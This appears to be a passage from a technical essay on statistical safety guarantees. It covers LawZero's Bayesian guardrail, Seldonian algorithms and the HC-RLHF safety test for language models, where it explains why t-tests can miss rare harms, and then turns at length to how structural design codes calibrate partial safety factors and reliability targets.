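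A further assumption is that the guardrail would be adequate if the Predictor matched the posterior exactly. Checking each answer separately doesn't ensure this. If the threshold were 0.01 and the effects added up, 1,000 permitted answers could raise the log-odds of harm by 10, multiplying the odds by about 22,000. The paper suggests dividing a total risk budget among the answers but leaves the details to future work.

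It also proposes testing the claim about R by training many Predictors, grouping them by loss, and searching each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not prove it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* likewise describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee".

The system is at an early stage. The 2026 paper gives requirements for converting raw text into the labelled statements that the Predictor needs, but no finished algorithm. In July, Patriquin (2026) reported in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that LawZero had about 40 staff and that its immediate goal was a guardrail for existing commercial models. LawZero has since announced that Canada and Germany have committed up to $300 million. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in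 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026).

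## Seldonian algorithms: a proved confidence bound replaced by a t-test

The Bayesian guardrail's guarantee depends on the unknown prior weight of the true theory, but a Seldonian algorithm needs no prior and no model of the world. It trains a model, tests it on held-out data, and returns it only if the test gives high confidence that the model stays within a limit set by the user. The proved version of the test uses Hoeffding's inequality, which needs a lot of data, so researchers often use Student's t-test instead. The t-test works well for common harms, but for rare ones its error rate can be several times the stated rate.

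### What the user asks for

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), named the framework after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user supplies a measure g of unacceptable behaviour, which is positive when a model is unacceptable, and a probability δ. The algorithm must then satisfy

P(g(returned model) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

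One example is a program that classifies tumours and should have at most a 0.1% probability of calling a malignant tumour benign. Here g is the true miss rate minus 0.001. The user has to provide a way to estimate the miss rate from data, but doesn't have to know its true value for any model.

The probability comes from the random choice of training data. With δ = 0.05, if a hospital collected new data and trained a new model many times, at most about 5% of these runs would return an unacceptable model. When the algorithm can't establish that a model is acceptable, it returns "no solution found", which counts as acceptable because the hospital can keep its existing method.

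The 5% is therefore a share of all runs, not of the models the algorithm returns. If every candidate were slightly over the limit, the test could wrongly pass 5 out of 100, and all 5 returned models would be unacceptable. An algorithm that never returns a model satisfies the constraint trivially, so a fair evaluation also has to report how often the algorithm returns one.

### The split, the search and the test

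Thomas and colleagues' regression algorithm works in three steps:

1. It puts 20% of the data in one set and 80% in another.
2. It uses the smaller set to search for the most accurate model that it expects to pass the test. A model chosen because it looks safe on this set will usually look less safe on new data, so the t-test version doubles the margin when it predicts the result.
3. It uses the larger set to compute an upper confidence bound on g for that one candidate. If the bound is at most zero, it returns the model. Otherwise, it returns "no solution found".

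The separate test set matters because a search may cover thousands of models, and some unsafe ones will look safe by luck. If 20 unsafe models each have an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A developer who keeps adjusting a rejected model and retesting it on the same data has the same problem.

The proof depends only on the third step. The search can use a neural network, tuned hyperparameters or anything else, and a poor search only makes "no solution found" more likely. Similarly, LoSBO's multiplier affects the speed of the search but not its safety.

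### Hoeffding's inequality and the t-test

Suppose the test set has n independent measurements with an average of m. If every measurement lies in a range of width b, Hoeffding's inequality gives the upper bound

m + b√(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

Student's t-test gives

m + t·s/√n

where s is the standard deviation of the measurements and t is a number from a standard table, about 1.65 for δ = 0.05 and a large sample.

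Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution within the range, so its margin has to cover the most variable one. For a yes-or-no harm, the most variable case is one that occurs half the time. The t-test uses the variation in the sample instead, but its error rate is exact only if the sample average follows a normal distribution. By the central limit theorem, this becomes approximately true as the sample grows, but the theorem doesn't give the sample size needed in a particular case.

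With 1,000 samples and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's margin is 0.039. If 1% of the samples show harm, the t-test's margin is about 0.005, and Hoeffding's inequality would need about 56,000 samples to match it. The table also includes the exact binomial bound of Clopper and Pearson, which applies to yes-or-no outcomes and assumes only that the samples are independent draws with the same chance of harm:

| Harmful cases in 1,000 | t-test | Exact binomial | Hoeffding |
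|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30% | 3.9% |
| 1 | 0.26% | 0.47% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 1.5% | 1.7% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 11.6% | 11.7% | 13.9% |

For common harms, the upper bound from the t-test is nearly the same as the exact bound. As harmful cases become rarer, the t-test bound falls further below the exact one, and it is zero when the sample contains no harmful cases.

Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if it relies on "reasonable but false assumptions", such as that the sample average is normally distributed. They defend the t-test as a practical compromise and point out that scientists commonly use it, even in high-risk medical research. But they warn against adding a normality assumption to the theorem and then calling the algorithm Seldonian, since real data will be only approximately normal.

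### A harm too rare for the sample

Suppose the tumour classifier, whose limit is 0.1%, has a true miss rate of 0.2%. With 1,000 malignant tumours in the test set, the chance that it misses none is 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or 13.5%. Every measurement is then zero, so the standard deviation and the t-test's margin are also zero, and the model passes. A single miss raises the upper bound to 0.26%, so the model fails.

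The t-test therefore passes this unacceptable model 13.5% of the time, although δ sets the maximum at 5%. If the true rate is just above 0.1%, the test's error rate rises to 37%. The error rate falls slowly with more data. For a model just over the limit, it is still 20% with 3,000 samples and 6.7% with 10,000.

Neither of the other two bounds would pass any model here, because both stay above 0.1% even for a model that misses none of the 1,000 tumours. The exact bound needs about 3,000 tumours without a miss. "No solution found" is then the correct answer, since 1,000 tumours are too few to establish such a low rate. The t-test appears to need less data partly because it treats a sample without harm as proof that there is no harm.

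This problem is easy to avoid for yes-or-no harms, because the exact bound is almost as tight as the t-test whenever the t-test is reliable. Graded harms need a different bound, and Thomas and colleagues suggest the empirical Bernstein bound of Maurer and Pontil, which uses the measured variation but holds for any bounded data. In the example with 10 harmful cases in 1,000, it gives an upper limit of 2.7%. With no harmful cases, it gives 0.9% instead of zero.

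### Measurements on grades and insulin

Thomas and colleagues first compared the two tests on artificial data about job applicants. The algorithms had to predict each applicant's aptitude while keeping the difference in average prediction error between two groups below 0.1, with δ = 0.05. The Hoeffding version needed about 300,000 applicants to return a model in most trials, and the t-test version needed about 10,000. Over 200 trials at each sample size, the Hoeffding version never returned an unacceptable model, while the t-test version returned one in fewer than 5% of trials. Ordinary regression had a lower prediction error than either, because accuracy and equal treatment conflicted in these data.

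The next experiment predicted the grades of 43,303 Brazilian students, on a four-point scale, from their entrance exam scores. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, with a gap of about 0.27 points between the average errors. The t-test version, with a limit of 0.05 on the gap, reduced it to 0.03. Adding a penalty for unequal errors worked only with the right weight, since a weight of 0.1 left a gap of 0.26 and a weight of 1 left 0.04.

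A classification experiment on the same students measures the failure rate, which the regression experiment doesn't because its 43,303 training sets were almost identical, each leaving out just one student. Thomas and colleagues ran 250 trials for each of five definitions of fairness at each training set size. The Hoeffding and t-test versions both kept their failure rates below 5% for every definition and size. Standard classifiers usually broke the fairness limits at every size. Two methods designed for fairness, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, often broke them with small training sets, even for the definitions they were built to enforce.

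A third experiment adjusted insulin doses for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The algorithm chose among 27 ranges of settings for a formula that calculates the dose before a meal, and it was not allowed to make low blood sugar worse than under the initial settings. In 200 trials for each amount of data, the t-test version never broke this constraint. It sometimes found an improvement with one month of data and always did with about five months. A similar algorithm without the constraint often made low blood sugar worse with little data, and needed about 75 days of data to be safe 95% of the time. The t-test version also began to return solutions frequently at about 75 days, so the safety test caused little delay.

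When the constraint was changed to forbid any increase in high blood sugar, each of the 27 options either violated the constraint or made treatment worse overall. The algorithm correctly returned "no solution found" in every trial.

These results support the t-test for the kinds of harm the experiments measured. Unequal error rates show up in any large sample, and the blood sugar measure averages 1,441 readings a day. The insulin test did rely on the normal approximation with very little data. Only about a quarter of the days fell within any one of the 27 ranges, which leaves seven or eight days from a month of data. But none of the experiments included a harm likely to be missing from the test set.

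### The same test for language models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applied the framework to chatbots. Its method, HC-RLHF, builds on Safe RLHF, which uses human judgements to learn a reward score for helpfulness and a cost score for harm. Safe RLHF trains the language model to raise the average reward while keeping the average cost at or below a threshold. HC-RLHF adds a t-test on 4,000 held-out prompts with δ = 0.1, and returns the model only if the upper bound on its average cost is at or below the threshold.

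During training, HC-RLHF adds a multiple of the cost's standard deviation to the average cost. This makes the constraint stricter, so the model is more likely to pass the test that follows. Two coefficients in this multiple, 4 and 2, are tuned hyperparameters, but they can't invalidate the test.

Chittepu and colleagues' theorem for HC-RLHF assumes that the cost estimates are normally distributed, and concludes that the algorithm returns an unsafe model with probability at most δ. The 2019 paper, which Philip Thomas also co-wrote, warned against this relabelling. By its definition, HC-RLHF is quasi-Seldonian. Chittepu and colleagues say that the t-test is exact only for normally distributed averages, and their appendix gives a version that uses Hoeffding's inequality.

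The t-test probably does little harm here. The cost is a graded score that varies between answers, so its average over 4,000 answers should be close to normal unless a few scores are extreme. The proved bound would also have been practical. If the scores were restricted to a range of 40 points, Hoeffding's margin for 4,000 prompts would be 0.68 points, which is small compared with the gaps of 2 to 4 points between thresholds in one of the paper's experiments.

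To measure the failure rate, Chittepu and colleagues ran the method 30 times on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using resampled sets of 1,000 training prompts. No run returned an unsafe model. Thirty independent runs without a failure would put the failure rate below 9.5% at 95% confidence, just under the promised 10%. But every candidate passed the safety test, so the result would have been the same without it.

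In another experiment, they lowered the cost threshold in steps from 0 to −12 and trained a 3-billion-parameter model once at each step. Safe RLHF met the thresholds of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. This suggests that the stricter training constraint helps, though one run per threshold can't show how often either method fails.

### What the cost score leaves out

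The guarantee covers only the average of a learned score, so harmless answers can offset harmful ones, as with CPO's cost limit. If nine in ten of a chatbot's answers are harmless and score −5, and the rest are harmful and score +20, the average is −2.5, which can pass with a threshold of 0.

The threshold has no fixed meaning, because the cost model's training uses only the difference between the scores of paired answers. Adding 5 to every score would leave the training loss unchanged but could turn a pass into a failure. Safe RLHF includes extra terms that raise the scores of harmful answers and lower those of harmless ones, which helps fix where zero lies. Chittepu and colleagues left these terms out but still treated a score above zero as harmful.

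The cost model can also be wrong about which answers are harmful, and the t-test does not account for those errors. Using more test prompts reduces sampling error but does not correct wrong scores. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) similarly says that drawing more answers and keeping the best by reward and cost leads to the best possible answer only if the reward and cost models are both accurate.

A separate judge, GPT-4o-mini, found a smaller improvement than the learned cost model's scores suggested. The cost model rated 97% to 99% of HC-RLHF's answers as safe. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4o-mini judged answers from the 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with HC-RLHF less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46 cases, more harmful in 29 and equal in 25. If the methods were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

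Chittepu and colleagues also assume that the mix of prompts after deployment will match the mix in the test. They acknowledge that harmful requests may become more common and that people may rephrase them to avoid detection. If harmful requests of one kind make up 0.1% of the test prompts and 5% of later ones, the average cost can rise above the threshold even if the model doesn't change.

### Later tests and constraints

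Several newer methods for language models keep a proved bound by counting violations instead of averaging a score. *COIN* (2025), which limits the error rate of the answers a model chooses to give, proves both an exact binomial version and a Hoeffding version of its bound. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) also starts from the exact binomial interval, but notes that its lower limit is often zero because harmful outputs are too rare to appear in the sample. To show that a model is safe, a developer needs the upper limit, which stays above zero.

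*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a version of Hoeffding's inequality that holds at every sample size at once, so a program can check the bound after each new answer and stop when the result is good enough. Repeating an ordinary t-test in this way would give an unsafe model many chances to pass. *Conformal Arbitrage* similarly limits the long-run frequency of undesirable events without assuming a particular distribution.

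Other work changes what the constraint measures. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) fine-tunes models under a chance constraint, which, like Canary's, limits how often harm passes a threshold. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), from Chittepu's laboratory, cites a direct successor to HC-RLHF that replaces expected cost with spectral risk measures, averages that give more weight to the worst outcomes. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) measures how many answers a model generates to a prompt before one is unsafe. In Angell and colleagues' experiment, sampling one answer per prompt missed most of the prompts that could produce harm.

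A safety test result also applies only to the model tested. In *Beyond Average Safety*, a small Qwen model's harm score rose from 0.35 after safety training to 0.64 after further standard fine-tuning in an experiment based on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A developer who fine-tunes a certified model therefore has to test it again, with new held-out data if the earlier results influenced the changes.

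## How structural codes set their partial safety factors

An engineer designing a steel beam multiplies each load by a number, usually above 1, reduces the strength by another number, and checks that the reduced strength still covers the increased load. The engineer uses these numbers, called partial safety factors, instead of calculating the beam's probability of failure. They are simple constants, like SafeOpt's multiplier of 2, but since about 1980 code writers have chosen many of them by working backwards from a stated probability of failure. That probability comes from a model of loads and strengths, and it may not match how often structures actually fail.

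### One factor, set by judgment

Until the 1960s, engineers worked with allowable stresses. They calculated the stress in a beam under its expected load and kept it below a fixed fraction of the stress at which the material yields or breaks. NIST's *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, a history by Bruce Ellingwood, gives the example of a limit at 60% of the yield stress, a safety factor of 5/3. Committees chose such factors from experience, and nobody knew what risk of failure they implied.

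A single safety factor applies equally to predictable and unpredictable loads. A roof's own weight is easier to estimate than the heaviest snowfall in 50 years. If two roofs have the same safety factor and the same design snow load, a heavy concrete roof is less likely to fail than a light one, because more of its total load is predictable.

The safety factor can also overstate the margin of safety when one load offsets another. The National Bureau of Standards' *NBS Special Publication 577*, the 1980 report that gave American codes their load factors, describes a structure whose weight compresses its base by 400 pounds per square inch while the wind pulls on one side with 500. The net tension is 100, half the material's tensile strength of 200, so the safety factor appears to be 2. But a 20% increase in the wind load raises the pull to 600 and the net tension to 200, and the structure fails.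 The report links this weakness to the failure of the Ferrybridge cooling towers in England.

Using a separate factor for each load avoids both problems. By 1977, the American concrete code multiplied the dead load (the structure's own weight and other permanent loads) by 1.4 and the live load (people, furniture and goods) by 1.7. It also multiplied bending strength by 0.9. The live load had a larger factor because it varies more, but the committee had chosen the values largely by judgment.

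### The reliability index

The reliability index, β, connects such factors to a probability. Let R be a member's strength and Q the effect of the loads on it, both uncertain. The simplest version of the index is the average margin between them, divided by the standard deviation of that margin:

β = (mean R − mean Q) / √(σ_R² + σ_Q²)

Suppose a beam's strength averages 100 with a standard deviation of 15, and its load averages 50 with a standard deviation of 5. Then β is 50/15.8, or 3.16. If both quantities are normally distributed, the failure probability is the normal tail beyond 3.16, about 0.08%.

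That probability depends heavily on the shape of the distributions. A lognormal strength can't be negative and has a thinner lower tail. Assuming one, with the same averages and standard deviations, raises the beam's index to 3.9 and lowers the failure probability to about 0.005%, a sixteenth of the earlier figure. Engineers rarely have enough data to determine the shape of the tail, so they call these probabilities notional and use them mainly to compare designs.

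C. Allin Cornell proposed a probability-based code in 1969. Early versions of the reliability index were flawed because their value depended on how one wrote the condition for failure. In an example from the National Bureau of Standards, the same steel beam has an index of 3.97 if one compares bending strength with bending load, and 4.28 if one compares stresses.

Hasofer and Lind removed the flaw in 1974 by measuring each variable in standard deviations from its mean. They defined β as the shortest distance from the point where every variable is at its mean to a combination that causes failure. This distance is the same however one writes the failure condition. In the example with lognormal strength, the nearest failure occurs when load and strength are both about 60. The strength has to move further than the load because it varies more. The distance a variable moves, divided by β, is its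 sensitivity, about 0.87 for the strength and 0.5 for the load.

*Optimal, reliability-based code calibration* (Sørensen, 2002) explains that the nearest failure point also gives the partial factors. The load factor is the load at that point divided by the load specified in the code. The strength factor is the specified strength divided by the strength at that point.

*Target reliability in (building) codes of practice* (Vrouwenvelder, 2023) reports that codes had no formal reliability targets before 1970. Its list of early targets includes a reliability index above 4 from a 1977 study by CIRIA, a British construction research body whose Report 63 proposed a rational basis for safety factors. In the United States, Ravindra and Galambos published load and resistance factors for steel in 1978. *An Introduction to Load and Resistance Factor Design for Steel Buildings* (Pinkham and Hansell) describes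 the essence of their method as assigning factors "on the basis of consistent reliability". But Ravindra and Galambos deliberately set the target failure probability about 300 times lower for connections than for beams, because they wanted connections to be safer than the beams they join. The National Bureau of Standards describes the size of that difference as arbitrary.

### Calibrating the American load factors

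By the late 1970s, the committees for steel, concrete and other materials were each moving towards probability-based rules, and they risked adopting incompatible load factors for the same building. In the summer of 1979, Ellingwood, Galambos, Cornell and James MacGregor met at the National Bureau of Standards to develop one set of load factors for all materials.

They first estimated the spread of strengths and loads, meaning the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. For a steel beam, the spread was 10% for the yield stress, 5% for the dimensions, and 6% for the error of the strength formula, judged against beam tests. The square root of the sum of their squares gives a combined spread of about 13%. The average beam's strength was 7% above its nominal value. The spread was 10% for dead load, 25% for the largest live load in 50 years, and 37% for the largest wind load. Where data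 were scarce, the four engineers relied on professional judgment.

Next, they calculated β for members that just satisfied the existing codes. The table shows some typical results, with the notional probability of failure over 50 years:

| Member under the old codes | β | Notional probability |
|---|---|---|
| Steel beam, dead and live load | 2.5 | 0.6% |
| Concrete beam in bending, dead and live load | 2.8 | 0.3% |
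| Concrete beam in shear, minimum reinforcement | 2.0 | 2.3% |
| Brick wall, inspected workmanship | 7.4 | 7 in 100 trillion |
| The same wall, uninspected | 4.7 | 1.3 in a million |
| Steel beam, earthquake load, Los Angeles | 1.5 | 6.7% |

Decades of judgment had left levels of safety far from uniform. The team still based its targets on existing practice, because engineers generally agreed that the most common designs were satisfactory. It set targets of 3.0 for dead load with live load or snow, 2.5 for combinations that include wind, and 1.75 for combinations that include earthquakes.

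The earthquake target allows a notional failure probability of 4%, about 30 times the probability allowed for live load. The team suspected that the simplified calculations for wind and earthquakes left out some effects that make buildings safer. It invited the profession to justify or raise the lower safety targets, and kept them in the meantime.

The last step was to fit the factors. For each ratio of live to dead load, the team calculated the strength a member would need to meet the target exactly, and the strength that a fixed set of factors would require. It then looked for the factors that minimised

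Σ wᵢ (R_target,i − R_factors,i)²

where wᵢ is the weight given to load ratio i, according to how common it is. The weights were the team's best estimates, without much data behind them.

The team didn't simply adopt the best fit. A dead-load factor of about 1.10 fitted best, but it used 1.2 because it doubted that engineers would accept anything so low. For steel beams, the best factors were 2.10 for live load and 2.32 for snow. For one common type of concrete beam, they were 1.83 and 1.93. The team wanted a single number for both loads and every material, so it chose 1.6 and adjusted the strength factors to compensate. A member carrying dead and live load then had to satisfy

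strength factor × nominal strength ≥ 1.2 × dead load + 1.6 × live load

In representative cases for steel beams, β ranged from 2.1 to 3.1 under the old rules. With the new load factors and a strength factor of 0.85, it ranged from 2.5 to 3.0.

Each material's committee could still choose its own strength factors, and the report charted the effect on β. For a steel beam with equal dead and live loads, a factor of 0.8 gives a β of 3.1, 0.85 gives 2.8, and 0.9 gives 2.5. Moving from 0.8 to 0.9 would reduce the required strength by 11% and multiply the notional failure probability by about six. "Trust Region Policy Optimization" gives no such estimate of the risk added by its choice of step size.

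The new factors entered the American load standard in 1982. NIST describes them as essentially unchanged about two decades later.

### How safe is safe enough

The Eurocodes, the European standards for structural design, set a target β of 3.8 over 50 years for ordinary buildings, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 7 in 100,000. The target is 3.3 where failure would have minor consequences and 4.3 where they would be severe. The American target of 3.0 corresponds to a failure probability 19 times as high as the Eurocode target of 3.8 does, but the two targets rest on different models of loads and strengths, so the comparison is weak evidence of which buildings are safer.

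The Eurocode also gives its ordinary target as 4.7 for a single year, a failure probability of 1.3 in a million. Over fifty years, that adds up to roughly the 50-year figure. Nadolski, Rózsás and Sýkora (2019), in *Calibrating Partial Factors*, point out that this conversion requires failures in different years to be independent. They aren't fully independent, since a beam that is too weak this year will still be too weak next year.

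The Joint Committee on Structural Safety, an international expert group, recommends an annual target of 4.2 for ordinary structures, which allows about ten times the Eurocode's failure probability. Its targets come from weighing the cost of extra safety against expected losses. Vrouwenvelder gives a simple version of this calculation. Let X be a design dimension that costs C₁ per unit, let the annual failure probability be exp(−X/a), and let a failure cost C_f. Over n years, the total cost is

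C₀ + C₁X + n · C_f · exp(−X/a)

where C₀ is the fixed cost. The total is lowest when the annual failure probability equals aC₁/(nC_f). If safety becomes twice as expensive, the best failure probability doubles, and if a failure would cost twice as much, it halves.

The committee's annual targets therefore range from 3.1, where safety is expensive and failure has minor consequences, to 4.7, where safety is cheap and the consequences are large. Köhler notes in *Target Reliability II* that it is hard to decide which of these classes a building belongs to. A single target for a whole class is already a simplification, because the best value differs between structures.

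### The Eurocode's design-value method

Finding the nearest failure point for every design takes a computer search. The Eurocode allows a shortcut that fixes the sensitivities in advance, at 0.8 for strength and 0.7 for the main load. Each variable's design value then depends only on that variable's distribution and the target β.

Take a concrete strength with a spread of 15%, which Sørensen gives as typical. The code specifies the characteristic strength, which 5% of specimens fall below. This lies 1.645 standard deviations below the average. The design strength lies 0.8 × 3.8 = 3.04 standard deviations below it, and only about 0.12% of specimens are weaker than that. For a lognormal strength, the standard deviations apply to the logarithm, and the partial factor is the ratio of the two values:

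γ = exp((3.04 − 1.645) × 0.15) ≈ 1.23

For a permanent load with a normal distribution and a spread of 10%, the characteristic value is the average. The design load is 0.7 × 3.8 = 2.66 standard deviations above it, so

γ = 1 + 2.66 × 0.10 ≈ 1.27

The beam with an average strength of 100 and an average load of 50 has a characteristic strength of 77.4, and dividing by 1.23 gives a design strength of 62.8. Its design load is 63.3, so it narrowly fails the check, even though its β of 3.9 is above the target of 3.8. The fixed sensitivities of 0.8 and 0.7 are slightly too cautious here. Their squares add up to 1.13 instead of the 1 that true sensitivities give, so the combined shift of the strength and load from their averages is larger than the target requires.

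The Eurocode's factor for permanent load is 1.35 rather than 1.27, partly because an engineer can also make errors in calculating the forces a load produces in a beam. Nadolski and colleagues write the 1.35 as the product of one factor for the load itself and another for this model uncertainty. Dividing 1.35 by 1.27 gives about 1.06 for the second factor.

Another way to check this is to combine the two sources of error before calculating the factor. Nadolski and colleagues assume a spread of 5% for errors in the calculated load effect, which raises the combined spread to 11% and the factor to 1.30. Slobbe, Rózsás and Yang (2022), in *Reliability-based calibration of design code formulas*, assume 10%, which gives 1.38. The code's factor of 1.35 lies between these two values.

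This shows that 1.35 is reasonable, but not that anyone derived it this way. Slobbe and colleagues report that most of the Eurocode factors for concrete structures came from expert judgment and calibration to earlier rules, and that good background documents are missing. They also found contradictory accounts, from experts and in documents, of which uncertainties the factor of 1.5 on concrete covers.

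### The factor for shear in concrete

The same factor of 1.5 appears in most of the Eurocode's formulas for concrete, whether they are based on well-understood physics or on curves fitted to test results. Slobbe and colleagues examined one of the fitted formulas, which predicts when a concrete slab without shear reinforcement will fail in shear. Engineers use it for floors, slab bridges and tunnel roofs.

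They compared the formula with a large database of laboratory tests. On average, the measured strength was 1.14 times the prediction, but the ratio had a spread of 24%. They then generated 15,120 slab designs with different thicknesses, concrete strengths, amounts of reinforcement and loads, and searched for the factor that brought the designs' reliability closest to the target.

The best factor was 1.80. The code's 1.5 is 17% lower, so slabs that just satisfy the current formula are on average well below the target. The design-value method gives a similar factor of about 1.84 when it accounts only for the formula's error, using an average of 1.14, a spread of 24% and a sensitivity of 0.8.

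Error in the formula generally accounted for more than 90% of the strength side's contribution to β. The factor that the code assigns to concrete as a material therefore has to cover mainly this error, so a better formula reduces it but better concrete hardly would. The shear formula in the *fib* Model Code 2010, an international model for concrete codes, fits the tests more closely, and slabs designed with it could carry about 13% more at the same reliability.

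The paper also gives a best factor of 1.53 for a modified Eurocode formula, in which Slobbe and colleagues first multiply the predicted strength by about 0.85. Dividing 1.53 by this correction gives the 1.80 for the formula engineers use, so the 1.53 does not support the existing factor of 1.5.

The result depends on the database being representative of real slabs, and on several modelling choices. For example, researchers disagree about whether to include errors in the calculated load effect separately. Leaving them out lowers the best factor for the modified formula from 1.53 to 1.42. Slobbe and colleagues call all such calibrations, including their own, "somewhat arbitrary" until engineers agree on standard models for the inputs.

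In 1980, the National Bureau of Standards had already found very low reliability indices for concrete beams in shear. It suggested a target index of 3.5 for shear, higher than the 3.0 for bending, because shear failures happen with little warning.

### One set of factors for many designs

Even well-calibrated safety factors relax the full analysis, in which every design meets the target. With fixed factors, designs meet it only on average over a class, and some fall short. TRPO makes a similar change when it limits the average KL divergence instead of the maximum.

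The shortfall arises because the ideal factors differ between designs. As snow makes up more of the total load on a roof, the total becomes less predictable and the ideal snow factor rises. According to Nadolski and colleagues, an older Hungarian standard allowed for this by raising its snow factor from 1.40 to 1.75 as snow's share of the load grew. The Eurocode uses a single factor of 1.5 for snow, wind and live load.

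Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023), in *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, measured the resulting scatter for the revised standards, due for publication by 2026. They calculated β for 810 types of design, covering steel, concrete, timber, masonry, aluminium and foundations, and weighted each by how common it is. The revised code lets each country choose among three rules for combining loads. The simplest applies the full factors to both permanent and variable loads. The other two allow reductions because both loads are unlikely to be extreme at once.

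| Rule for combining loads | Average β over 50 years | Standard deviation of β |
|---|---|---|
| Full factors on both loads | 3.74 | 0.46 |
| Reduce one load or the other, use the worse case | 3.51 | 0.39 |
| Permanent load alone, or both with the permanent load reduced | 3.48 | 0.37 |

The simplest rule comes closest to the target index of 3.8 on average but has the most scatter, with indices from 2.4 to 4.5. An index of 2.4 corresponds to a notional failure probability of 0.8%, about 110 times the probability at the target index and 2,400 times the probability at 4.5.

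Even when the average β is close to the target, the average probability of failure can also be higher than that average implies, because designs with a low β raise the probability far more than designs with a high β lower it. If β were normally distributed with an average of 3.74 and a standard deviation of 0.46, the average failure probability would be about 34 in 100,000, compared with 9 in 100,000 for a design with a β of exactly 3.74. Reducing the scatter therefore lowers the average failure probability of the whole class even when the average β stays the same.

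Most calibrations minimise the squared distance from the target, which penalises a design below the target as much as one equally far above it. Hansen and Sørensen proposed a formula that penalises shortfalls more. Its penalty for a β half a point below the target is more than four times the penalty for half a point above. When Slobbe and colleagues used it for the modified shear formula, the best factor rose only from 1.53 to 1.59. Sørensen notes that code writers could also set a minimum β for every failure mode they include. This would restore part of the original guarantee, but only for the designs in the calibration, and would require more material in the rest.

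### The dispute over the second-generation Eurocodes

Separate factors for each kind of variable load would remove much of the scatter. When Köhler and colleagues recalibrated the simplest rule this way, the standard deviation of β fell from 0.46 to 0.24. The best factors were very different from the present ones:

| Load | Present factor | Recalibrated factor |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 1.35 | 1.19 |
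| Live | 1.5 | 1.60 |
| Wind | 1.5 | 1.94 |
| Snow | 1.5 | 2.35 |

Wind and snow need larger factors mainly because the step from weather records to the load on a building is uncertain. Köhler and colleagues give this step a spread of 26% for both, compared with 10% for live load. They call their factors preliminary. They also argue that more consistent reliability would save material, because the present rules make many structures stronger than the target requires.

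Nadolski and colleagues similarly found that, for steel structures in Central Europe, the recommended factors give lower reliability than the Eurocode's stated target, and that live, wind and snow loads should have different factors.

Formichi, Landi and Croce (2025), in *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors*, disagree that the load factors need to rise. Engineers take wind and snow loads from national hazard maps, and several countries deliberately set the values on these maps too high. When Formichi and colleagues included this hidden margin in the calculation, the existing factors met the Eurocode's targets. Leaving it out made larger factors seem necessary, an increase they consider unjustified and a waste of material.

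For the present snow factor of 1.5 to give the same design load as 2.35, the map would have to overstate the characteristic snow load by 57%. The wind map would have to overstate its load by 29%. A hidden margin that varies between countries can't justify using one factor for all of them, so Formichi and colleagues call for a consistent way of drawing the maps.

European countries have used the three combination rules side by side for about 20 years. Going by the average indices, the least cautious rule should lead to nearly three times as many failures as the simplest one. Köhler and colleagues know of no evidence that any of these rules has raised failure rates.

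## Whether the codes' failure probabilities match real failures

The Eurocode's target for ordinary buildings, a failure probability of 7 in 100,000 over 50 years, is a notional value that does not come from counts of collapsed buildings. According to Vrouwenvelder's summary, the central value of the target comes from calibration to previous codes, and the target differs between classes of building for reasons of economics and human safety.

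The closest thing to a check against counted failures comes from oil and gas platforms in the Gulf of Mexico. After several hurricanes, engineers compared the platforms' predicted and actual survival and found the strength calculations roughly right, but the estimates of how large the waves could get were too low in part of the Gulf.

### How much rests on the tail

For a concrete strength with the typical spread of 15%, a normal and a lognormal distribution look almost the same near the average, but they differ greatly further out, where there are few measurements:

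| Chance that the strength is below | Lognormal | Normal |
|---|---|---|
| 63.4% of its average | 0.14% | 0.73% |
| 50% of its average | 0.00024% | 0.043% |

The two models differ by a factor of 5 in the first row and about 180 in the second. Ordinary testing can't settle which is right. If a laboratory breaks 100 specimens, the chance that none falls below 63.4% of the average is 87% under the lognormal model and 48% under the normal one, so finding none does little to distinguish them.

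Loads can be even harder to estimate, because the record may be shorter than the period the designer cares about. *Risk assessment in offshore standards with new metocean criteria* (Marshall, 2008) describes a platform installed in the Gulf of Mexico in 1967, when designers were using a 100-year wave of 57 feet. Two years later, Hurricane Camille hit it with 80-foot waves. Researchers then estimated the 100-year wave at a typical site in the region to be 75 feet. Every failure probability computed with the 57-foot wave was therefore wrong, even though the safety factors had not changed.

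### What a count of collapses would measure

It would take about 2.3 million building-years without a failure to show, at 95% confidence, that the true failure rate is no higher than the Eurocode's annual target of 1.3 in a million. A large country accumulates that many building-years in a single year, but its collapse statistics would still measure something different from the target.

One difference between the codes' failure probabilities and real failure rates is the meaning of failure. Köhler (2020), in *Reliability requirements for structural engineering decision making*, explains that partial safety factors control the reliability of one member or one failure mode, without considering how failures interact. An overloaded beam may not make the building collapse if neighbouring members can carry its load.

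The calculated failure probabilities also leave out human error. Matousek and Schneider's 1976 survey of structural failures traced most of them to errors in design, construction or use. The probability that a beam is too weak for its load is calculated for a correctly built beam, so it excludes the chance that someone misreads the drawing. Observed collapse rates could therefore be well above the calculated ones even if every load and strength distribution were exact.

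Köhler argues that code writers can nevertheless ignore gross errors when they choose a target. Let p be a design dimension, such as the thickness of a beam, and P(p) the annual failure probability. The cheapest design over the long run approximately satisfies

−dP/dp = C₁(r + ω)/(C₀ + H)

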